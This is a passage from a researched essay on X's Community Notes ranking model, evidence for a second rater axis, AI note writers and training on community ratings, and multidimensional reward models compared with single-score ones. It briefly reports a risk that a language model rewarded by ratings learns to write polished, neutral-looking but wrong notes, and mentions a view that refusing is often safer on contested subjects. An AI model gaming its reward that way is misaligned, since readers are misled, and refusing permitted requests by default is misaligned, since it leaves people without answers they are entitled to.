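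The religious note ranks first, although ten people rejected it, as many as rejected the partisan note. A believer and an atheist with the same politics have the same position on the axis, so the model can't attribute their disagreement to viewpoint. It leaves the note's average of 0.8 unchanged and treats it as broad support. If the model had a second axis, with believers at +1 and everyone else at −1, the religious note's score would also fall to 0.5.

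Even on the political axis, the correction depends on where zero lies. The example puts zero midway between the camps, but only the penalties determine its position, because we could shift every rater's position by the same amount and adjust the notes' scores to match without changing any predictions. If zero were at the average rater's position instead, the left would be at −0.4, the right at +1.6, and the partisan note would score 0.8 again.

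### What X has added

X now runs several versions of the model. Its ranking guide (Community Notes, 2025) describes a Core model for countries where the system is well established, an Expansion model for countries where it is newer, and Topic models for particular subjects. These use the same formula on different parts of the data. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) also lists models for particular groups of raters and a newer method of combining ratings, and finds that each still represents viewpoint with one number. Splitting the data by topic lets the axis differ between subjects, but it doesn't help when a single note divides people in two ways.

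Other rules now supplement the score. A note's position must be less than 0.5 from zero, which blocks strongly partisan notes whatever their score. X also marks a note as not helpful if enough raters on both sides of the axis reject it. A note needs a higher score to appear if more raters call it incorrect than their positions would predict. X holds every qualifying note for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings. According to Community Notes, a separate model can extend the wait to 180 minutes if it predicts the note will lose its helpful status.

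The Core model also fits the data twice. In the 2022 version, the first fit gave every note a provisional label, and the second mostly kept raters who had agreed with at least 66% of those labels. Together with similar rules for note writers, this removed about half of the raters and ratings. The filter may make a second kind of disagreement harder to detect, because someone who often dissents for religious reasons could lose their influence on the final scores.

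### Does the axis match left and right?

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) fitted the model to 133 million ratings and compared the result with independent measures of politics. They estimated the political positions of X accounts from which members of parliament each one followed, and used an expert survey of parties to interpret those positions.

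In the United States, the axis closely matches the left–right political divide. Notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero 95.0% of the time, and notes on posts by Democrats fell on the other side 94.6% of the time. For a random pair of notes from opposite sides of the axis, the left–right positions of the people who wrote the posts correctly predict which note is on which side 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

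Across 13 countries, the main political division in each country did about as well, averaging 81% and ranging from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. That division isn't always between left and right. In Japan and Brazil, the axis also partly reflected hostility to elites and institutions. Raters in two countries with the same score on the axis may therefore disagree with their compatriots about different things.

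These comparisons show what the model's axis represents, but they can't show whether raters differ in other ways, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fitted only one axis.

### Evidence for a second axis

The model's designers, Wojcik and colleagues, tried a second axis in 2022. It lowered the error on held-out ratings from 0.076 to 0.073, or about 4%. They had only 124,241 ratings to fit, so they kept one axis to avoid overfitting and expected to add more axes as the number of contributors grew.

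Andreou and Sirivianos repeated the test with far more data. They held out 2% of the ratings in a July 2026 release with 55.7 million usable ratings and measured the typical error on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Number of axes | Typical error on held-out ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.289 |

A second axis reduces prediction error by 6%, and a third barely reduces it further. The improvement from the second axis is only slightly larger than in 2022, but it appeared in all five random splits of the data the researchers tried. When they shuffled the ratings at random, the second axis no longer improved prediction, though noise alone still made it account for half of the variance in the notes' positions.

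To check whether the second axis simply separated notes by subject, the researchers estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings on both subjects. For COVID notes, one axis reduced the error from 0.384 to 0.335, and two axes reduced it to 0.271. For Ukraine notes, the error fell from 0.383 to 0.352 and then to 0.282. On both subjects, the second axis reduced the error more than the first, even though the model had learned it entirely from other topics.

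Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions because notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. This interpretation is much less certain than the existence of the axis. They had no direct measure of anyone's trust, and the second axis in the COVID and Ukraine test correlated only weakly with the one in the full data. Part of the second axis may also reflect region or language. Active raters form two camps on the political axis but are spread continuously along the second, so a rule that looks for agreement between "both sides" would have to divide them somewhere in the middle.

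### Which notes appear

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 12.0% of the notes that call a post misleading reached the public, while X rejected 2.8% and the other 85.2% remained undecided. Among notes on scams, 39% reached the public. Notes about elections did so less often than other notes from the same period.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
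| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes that divide raters on the second axis are also less likely to be published. Andreou and Sirivianos took notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, and sorted them into five equal groups by their distance from zero on the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group nearest zero and 11.7% of those in the furthest group.

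The model made the opposite error with the religious note in the example, ranking it too high. The difference probably comes from who rated the notes. If half of the 50 raters had been believers, the religious note would have averaged 0.5, and a one-axis model would have ranked it low as well. In the real data, among all notes that barely divided left from right, the average score fell from 0.79 in the nearest group to 0.58 in the furthest. With two axes, it fell from 0.80 to 0.56. A second axis would therefore change these notes' average score very little, though one axis could still overrate some notes and underrate others, with the errors cancelling out in the average.

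So adding an axis to the formula wouldn't by itself get these notes published. The one-axis model loses the information that people at one end of the second axis like them, but X would need a new rule to use that information, and the choice of rule isn't obvious. Requiring agreement across both axes would publish fewer notes, while accepting agreement across either one would publish more, including some strongly partisan ones. Some of the unpublished notes may also just be less helpful.

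### Is silence a failure?

DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false rumour from June 2026 that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared because raters couldn't agree even on facts they could check. A true note that one side dislikes can get the same ratings as a false note that only one side likes, and the model has no other input to distinguish them.

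Organized groups can exploit the need for agreement. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel whose owner asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note that had already appeared as not helpful. The note lost its helpful status about a day later. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) object that the model gives careful and careless raters equal influence after accounting for ideology. They propose estimating each rater's quality, but keep the single axis.

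The low display rate may also discourage contributors. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that about 10% of notes were shown, that this share was falling, and that people write more notes after X publishes one of theirs.

Defenders can reply that the system is meant to find agreement. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the system's makers recalls COVID as a good test because they wanted notes that even people who normally disagree would find helpful. Evidence suggests that the model does this better than a vote. In a survey of Twitter users, Democrats rated the notes it chose about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful. In a separate live experiment, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the annotated posts. Twitter employees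 ran both studies, but the second used random assignment, which makes its result hard to dismiss.

*The trust consensus paradox*, by ISD, a research group that studies online disinformation, finds that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes. It also finds that the features that earn this trust make the system slow and less effective on polarizing subjects. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a label that a platform attaches to people's posts, provided something else deals with election rumours.

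The model may also have changed how people rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before the 2022 switch with the seven months after it. Contributors' estimated positions became less sharply divided into two camps, even among people active in both periods. Negative interactions rose from 32% to 39% of the total but followed camp lines less closely. Ten outside evaluators gave later notes higher marks on average, though the difference could be due to chance.

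Bertani and colleagues had no comparison group, and the platform changed in other ways at the same time, so they can't show that the new model caused the changes they observed. If it did, the rule for publishing notes partly shapes the axis it uses, because raters who know that approval from one side is no longer enough to publish a note have less reason to vote with their side.

### AI writers and the score as a reward

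In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while people continue to do all the rating. The researchers, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, argue that trust in the system depends on who judges the notes, not who writes them, and that AI could cover far more posts than volunteers can, and do so much faster.

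X opened the system to AI writers later that year. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the think tank R Street, examined data from September 2025 to March 2026, by which time 27 AI accounts had enrolled. AI-written notes go through the same rating process as human-written ones. In posts on X, Community Notes credited the best AI writers with a 50% increase in helpful English notes in one week, and announced that one of them had written more than 1,000 helpful notes. X also began giving top AI writers feedback on how people had rated their notes, and introduced Collaborative Notes, which an AI system drafts and contributors then improve.

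Li and colleagues propose also using the ratings to train the language models that write notes, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Developers would first train a reward model to predict how various kinds of raters would judge a new note. They would then combine these predictions into the note's expected score iₙ, and train the language model to write notes with high expected scores. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for something quite different, training on preferences inferred from how often papers are cited.

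RLCF therefore places raters on an axis and gives each note a single score. The axis corrects for a political majority among the raters, but any other disagreement goes into the score as ordinary approval or disapproval.

Training would magnify the effect. Suppose a language model is equally likely to write each of the three notes in the example, and developers train it with the notes' scores as rewards, using the idealized formula from the first section with β = 10. It would become about 20 times as likely to write the religious note as the partisan one, and 2.7 times as likely to write it as the moderate one. The reward model might correctly predict that atheists will dislike the religious note, but the scoring formula would discard that information. The result would also depend on which raters the developers simulated. With equal numbers of believers and atheists on each political side,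 the religious note's score would drop to 0.5, and the language model would favour the moderate note.

Li and colleagues are more concerned about other risks. If raters reward polish more than accuracy, a model could learn to write notes that look neutral and well sourced but are wrong. It could also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, or produce more notes than people have time to rate. They suggest also rewarding notes with a new style or approach. This would counter the blandness, but the model still wouldn't learn which raters a note had failed to persuade.

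## Comparison tests: single-score and richer preference models

A single score per response can't record which raters the response fails to satisfy. A model can keep more of that information by storing several numbers for each rater, each response, or both. When researchers compare such models with single-score reward models, the results depend mostly on the data. The richer models are much more accurate on preferences that researchers construct so that no single score can fit them. On other data, they are usually one or two percentage points more accurate, and sometimes no more accurate at all.

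### Ideal points for raters

PAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, gives each rater an ideal point. Estimating every point separately would take a lot of data, so PAL builds each one from a few shared prototypes:

a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Here a is the rater's ideal point and p₁ to p_K are the prototypes. Each rater has their own weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. A small neural network, f, turns responses and ideal points into positions, and the rater tends to prefer the nearer response, as in the basic ideal point model. Training adjusts the network, the prototypes and the weights together.

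Suppose f leaves positions unchanged, and the prototypes are a left-wing believer at (−2, 1), a left-wing atheist at (−2, −1) and a right-wing atheist at (2, −1). A rater with weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 has an ideal point of (−0.4, −0.2), which is slightly left-wing and slightly secular. The food bank speech that thanks the government and closes with a prayer is at (−1, 1), and the other speech is at (1, −1). The squared distances are 1.8 and 2.6, so the rater picks the first speech with probability σ(0.8), or 69%. With the political axis alone, the probability would be 83%.

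With K prototypes, ideal points can vary in at most K − 1 independent directions. Two prototypes therefore put all raters on a line, although f can bend that line into a curve. For a new rater, developers keep the network and prototypes fixed and estimate only the weights. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so the same person can want a short answer to one question and a long answer to another.

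Chen and colleagues tested PAL on human comparisons of summaries and of AI-generated images, and on partly synthetic data with built-in differences between personas. They describe its accuracy as competitive with strong existing reward models, although PAL trains only a small network on top of an existing model. This makes PAL more efficient, but it doesn't show that modeling real raters requires several ideal points. Chen and colleagues partly blame the data, because the collectors gave raters rigid criteria that obscure differences in taste.

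### Vectors for responses

Raters with different ideal points can together produce a majority cycle, as the three raters in the plane did. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent cycles without describing raters at all. Their General Preference Model (GPM) gives each response a vector. With two coordinates, the log-odds of preferring y to z are

s(y, z) = y₁z₂ − y₂z₁

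and the probability is σ(s). Swapping y and z reverses the sign of s, which is what mathematicians mean by calling the formula skew-symmetric. If the second coordinate of every response is 1, the formula reduces to y₁ − z₁, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose A is at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87), evenly spaced around a circle. Then s is 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so the model predicts a 70% preference in each case. Larger versions use more pairs of coordinates and add up the results. With enough pairs, GPM can fit any pattern of preference shares among a fixed set of responses.

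A model that reads two responses side by side can also represent cycles, but comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 readings, and the order in which the two responses are presented can change the result. GPM needs only one reading per response.

However, GPM uses the same response vectors for all raters. If half of them want a prayer and half don't, GPM predicts 50% for everybody, as Bradley–Terry does. Its extra dimensions describe the population's combined preferences and don't distinguish between individual raters.

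### Constructed cycles

To test GPM, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated several responses to each prompt on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They picked sets of three responses in which A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another and C beat A on a third, and used those results as the correct answers. GPM predicted every comparison correctly in all four versions of the test. Bradley–Terry was right on 50% to 63% of them, which they liken to random guessing. The most a single score could have achieved was 67%, because a ranking of three responses in a cycle can match at most two of the three comparisons.

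The researchers changed the criterion from one pair to the next, so no rater held these preferences. The test shows only that GPM can learn a cycle when the data contain one.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, made the test harder by adding a fourth response that beats the other three, like the compromise D in the earlier example. A GPM with two coordinates can't represent this, because a response on the circle beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and the three responses in a cycle can't all fit within half a turn. Four coordinates are enough in principle.

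Their own model adds an ordinary reward to the GPM formula:

s(y, z) = r(y) − r(z) + c(y, z)

The reward r can rank the best response first, while the cyclic term c, which is a GPM, models preferences among the other three. On the constructed data, this combination learned faster than a four-coordinate GPM and ended up more accurate.

### The size of the cyclic part

Any set of log-odds splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part in exactly one way. A response's transitive score is its average log-odds against all the responses, counting its log-odds against itself as zero. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the differences between these scores from the log-odds, and it averages to zero for each response.

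In the earlier population on a line, 55% preferred A to B, 70% preferred B to C and 60% preferred A to C. The transitive scores are 0.20 for A, 0.22 for B and −0.42 for C. Subtracting their differences from the log-odds leaves 0.21 each for A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a third of the cycle sum of 0.64. This cyclic part makes up 15% of the total squared log-odds. A cyclic part can therefore appear even when, as here, the majorities contain no cycle and one axis describes the raters perfectly.

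The cyclic share of real preferences remains unknown. Huang and colleagues measured how accurately their model predicts preferred responses, which doesn't measure that share. The size of the fitted cyclic term isn't a reliable measure either, because the term is purely cyclic only if the response vectors average to zero. In one of their trained models the average was (0.13, −0.51), and they acknowledge that the term may have absorbed some of the ordinary ranking.

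### Results on ordinary benchmarks

Both teams trained models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters on about 80,000 comparisons, then tested them on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. Huang and colleagues also used RewardBench 2, a harder successor. The table shows the average percentage correct for the best version of each model, with the number of dimensions in brackets.

| Benchmark, model size and study | Bradley–Terry | GPM | Reward plus cyclic term |
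|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2 billion, Zhang and colleagues | 74.9 | 82.3 (6) | – |
| RewardBench, 2 billion, Huang and colleagues | 79.8 | 81.0 (2) | 82.2 (2+1) |
| RewardBench, 8 billion, Zhang and colleagues | 90.6 | 91.9 (8) | – |
| RewardBench, 8 billion, Huang and colleagues | 90.5 | 91.1 (2) | 92.0 (4+1) |
| RewardBench 2, 2 billion, Huang and colleagues | 55.9 | 56.4 (4) | 57.6 (2+1) |
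| RewardBench 2, 8 billion, Huang and colleagues | 70.1 | 70.1 (2) | 71.0 (2+1) |

The largest gain, 7.4 points for the small GPM, shrank in the rerun. With two dimensions, GPM beat Bradley–Terry by 5.5 points in the first study and by 1.2 in the second. The gap narrowed mainly because the second team's Bradley–Terry model was much better.

The advantage of adding a separate reward is also small compared with the variation between designs. In the 8-billion-parameter version with 4+1 dimensions, removing one of the constraints meant to improve the model raised its RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points. Huang and colleagues emphasize their model's results on questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 74.5% and Bradley–Terry scored 73.5%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 102 questions, in which case the two models' scores would differ by one question.

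Neither benchmark tests disagreement between people. RewardBench gives one accepted and one rejected response for each prompt, and a preference cycle needs at least three responses. In most of RewardBench 2, the model has to pick the best of four responses. A single score could in principle get all of these right, so the gains probably come from something other than representing cycles, such as easier training or the way GPM changes the weight of each dimension with the prompt.

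Zhang and colleagues then trained chatbots with each preference model, using two training methods and two sizes of preference model. GPT-4 Turbo judged the chatbots' responses against its own. After three rounds, the chatbots trained with GPM had higher win rates than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all four cases, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. But the GPM-trained chatbots wrote longer responses, and after a correction for length their win rates were lower in all four cases, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

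Huang and colleagues' combined model reached a length-corrected win rate of 43.0%, against 40.1% for Bradley–Terry, when both used the same training method and a small preference model. With the larger preference model, both scored 40.6%.

### Several scores with personal weights

Reward-basis methods, such as the one by Barreto and colleagues, give each rater personal weights on several scores that all raters share:

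reward for rater i = w_i1·v₁(y) + w_i2·v₂(y) + … + w_iK·v_K(y)

The scores v₁ to v_K are called bases. Suppose v₁ measures credit to the government and v₂ measures religious content. The first food bank speech scores 1 on both, and the second scores 0 on both. A left-wing atheist with weights of 2 and −1 gives the first speech a reward of 1 and picks it over the second 73% of the time. Another left-wing atheist, who dislikes religious content more, has weights of 1 and −2 and picks the first speech only 27% of the time.

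The experiments by Eldagla and colleagues remain the clearest test of this design. Personal weights helped greatly on simulated raters but gave no reliable improvement on PRISM or Community Alignment.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses reward bases to keep an AI system up to date as values change. Developers learn the bases once from a large dataset. Later they ask new people a small number of the original questions and estimate only their weights. The demonstration uses simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with different weights on six moral concerns such as care, equality and authority. Because these people are simulated, the demonstration shows how the procedure works but doesn't measure a gain on real disagreement. The method also can't represent a new concern that none of the bases captures, because it updates only the weights.

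### Matching the vote with several rewards

All the methods with personal weights need to know which rater made each choice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, need only the share of raters on each side. They train a small ensemble of reward models and give each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The ensemble's predicted share for y over z is

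p̂(y, z) = total weight of the reward models that score y above z

The training loss is the average squared gap between p̂ and the actual share. Three equally weighted rewards exactly reproduce the two-thirds majorities of the earlier cycle if one ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B.

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight rewards on each of four datasets. Three contain human judgments, with an average of 3.5 to 7.6 raters per pair, and the fourth uses scores from models. The baseline was the best possible single reward that counts every majority as unanimous. In many cases an ensemble of two to four rewards had a smaller error on new prompts, and the improvement levelled off at around six rewards.

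This baseline, which always predicts the observed majority's choice, is easy to beat. Suppose four raters judge each pair by tossing a coin. The baseline's average squared error is then 0.125. Two rewards with exactly opposite rankings predict 50% every time and have half that error, even though the raters have no distinct viewpoints to discover. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model could also predict 50%. The comparison does make sense for the behavior of a heavily trained chatbot, which tends to give the majority's preferred response nearly every time.

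The number of rewards also can't be used to infer how many dimensions raters differ on. If developers could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen raters, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), whether those raters disagreed about one thing or fifty. Different populations can also produce the same shares in every pairwise comparison. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the raters in the second. Halpern and colleagues accept that no method can recover the true groups from such data, and aim only to match the shares.

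### Readable features

Another approach is to find which features of responses the choices depend on. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this for seven datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. For each pair, they converted the two responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few features, on these differences. It used 32 features for each dataset, and about four were active for a typical pair. A language model examined pairs with high values of each feature and described the feature in words, such as "uses emojis".

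Movva and colleagues measured prediction with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The readable features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. That share ranged from 93% on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, to 30% on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

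Different pairs activate different features, so a whole dataset may need more than four dimensions even if each pair has only four active features. A feature's effect can also change direction between datasets. Jokes made responses more popular on Reddit and LMArena but less popular in HH-RLHF. Refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points on LMArena, where the alternative to a refusal was often an unsafe answer. A reward model trained on a mixture of such datasets has to reconcile preferences from different settings as well as different people.

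Some features concern politics, but they mostly describe how a response handles a controversial subject. In PRISM, a neutral tone without partisan language raised the win rate by 9 points and declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14, but neither feature distinguishes left from right.

In Community Alignment, the effects of five features varied with raters' politics after a correction for multiple tests. The evidence was strongest for cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details, followed by environmental sustainability. The other three features concerned community relationships, technology-based solutions and food. So this dataset contains political differences even though it has no political prompts. The tests don't show that these differences are large, because even small ones can be statistically significant in a dataset of this size.

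Raters differed most on whether they preferred information in paragraphs or in a list, with a spread nearly twice as large as for any other feature. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and preferences varied with age, education and gender. When Movva and colleagues gave each rater a personal weight on this feature alone, learned from 16 conversations per rater, AUC on new choices rose by up to 1.1%.

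This is in effect a model of raters with one axis, which runs from lists to paragraphs. Its gain is consistent with Eldagla and colleagues' finding on the same dataset. Movva and colleagues already knew which feature divided people, while Eldagla and colleagues' method had to discover useful directions and started from a stronger reward model, which left less to improve.

### More data and harder interpretation

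Learning a rater's weights takes repeated judgments from that person. Freedman cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons can be enough once the bases are known, but learning the bases still takes a large dataset that records who made each choice. Calibrated ensembles don't need rater identities, but they need several people to judge each pair, and many datasets have only one judgment per pair. GPM doesn't model individual raters, so it needs neither their identities nor several judgments per pair.

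Learned bases have no labels, and the data doesn't determine their directions. Developers could replace two bases with their sum and difference, adjust everyone's weights to match, and get the same predictions. The political axes from NOMINATE have the same ambiguity. Readable features are easier to inspect, and they let developers adapt a response's format to the user without changing its politics. Movva and colleagues recommend such selective personalization to avoid echo chambers, although it reduces accuracy somewhat.

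### One answer for everyone

A personal assistant can use each person's own weights, but a system that gives everybody the same answer has to combine them. Averaging personal rewards, the obvious method, produces one score per response no matter how many dimensions the model has, because the average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyzed this method, which other researchers had proposed for deciding whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable accident. In their model, each person scores options with a unit-length vector of weights, and the car uses the average vector. People belong to one of two groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights. The options vary equally in all directions.

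Suppose 70% of people have weights (1, 0) and the other 30% have weights (0, 1). The average, (0.7, 0.3), is 23° from the majority's vector and 67° from the minority's, so the minority wins 23 out of 90, or 26%, of disputed cases, slightly less than its share of the population. This shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. If their vectors were 150° apart, the minority would win only 13%.

If people report their weights strategically, the minority can lose every disputed case. In the example, the majority can report (0.90, −0.43), which makes the average point exactly along (1, 0), the direction the majority wants. The minority can't do better by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority gets its way like this at every equilibrium in which neither group randomizes. When the groups are almost opposite and similar in size, no such equilibrium exists.

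Raters of AI responses don't report weights directly, so to exploit the average they would have to submit many misleading comparisons and know something about what others want. But even when everyone reports honestly and the model represents the minority's preferences exactly, the minority still gets less than its share.

Taking the median on each dimension removes the incentive to misreport in this two-group model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Choosing one person at random and applying that person's preferences gives the minority exactly 30% of disputed cases, and nobody gains by lying. Critics usually object that this leaves important decisions to chance.

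Similarly, Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate language model on each reward in an ensemble and picking one at random for each request, according to its weight. That seems reasonable for stories or wedding toasts. On highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. A system could also show several answers, merge them into one, or let the user choose.

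Freedman proposes a vote in which a jury of personalized reward models ranks candidate responses and a voting rule picks the winner. The main rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-place rankings. Adding a near-copy of an existing response doesn't change the outcome under this rule, which is useful when a language model writes the candidates. Changing the jury or the rule can still change the result substantially, so designers have to justify both choices, but at least other people can see and question them.

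### Improving a single linear reward

Developers can reduce some failures of a single score by changing how they fit it, without adding dimensions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features. Such a reward projects all responses onto a single direction, so it can produce only some of the possible rankings. For example, if length is the only feature, the reward can rank responses only from shortest to longest or the reverse.

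Some researchers look for reward functions that satisfy two voting axioms. The first is that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response should get the higher score. The second is that if the majority preferences contain no cycle, the scores should agree with all of them. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training can violate both axioms.

The first method adds a separate correction to each response's score and finds the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms by a chosen margin. In the earlier example, every rater ranked an 800-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 200-word answer last. With scores of 8, 1 and 2 respectively, raising the 100-word answer's score by slightly more than 1 gives the right order. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method drops enough of them to break the cycles but keeps all the unanimous ones. A majority winner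 still gets the highest score.

The total correction measures how far the group's ranking is from an ordering along one direction. If it is zero, a single direction satisfies the axioms. A positive total is less conclusive because the required margin may have been too large.

A developer can't apply these corrections to responses that raters have never judged. So Nasipuri and colleagues propose a second method that also penalizes the weighted sum itself for each comparison it gets wrong, and then uses only the weighted sum. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, this reduced violations of the two axioms by 16% compared with a linear Bradley–Terry model, but most violations remained. Respecting more majority votes also means giving up some of the broadly acceptable compromises that Bradley–Terry favors through the Borda score, and a rater who is usually in the minority may be no better off.
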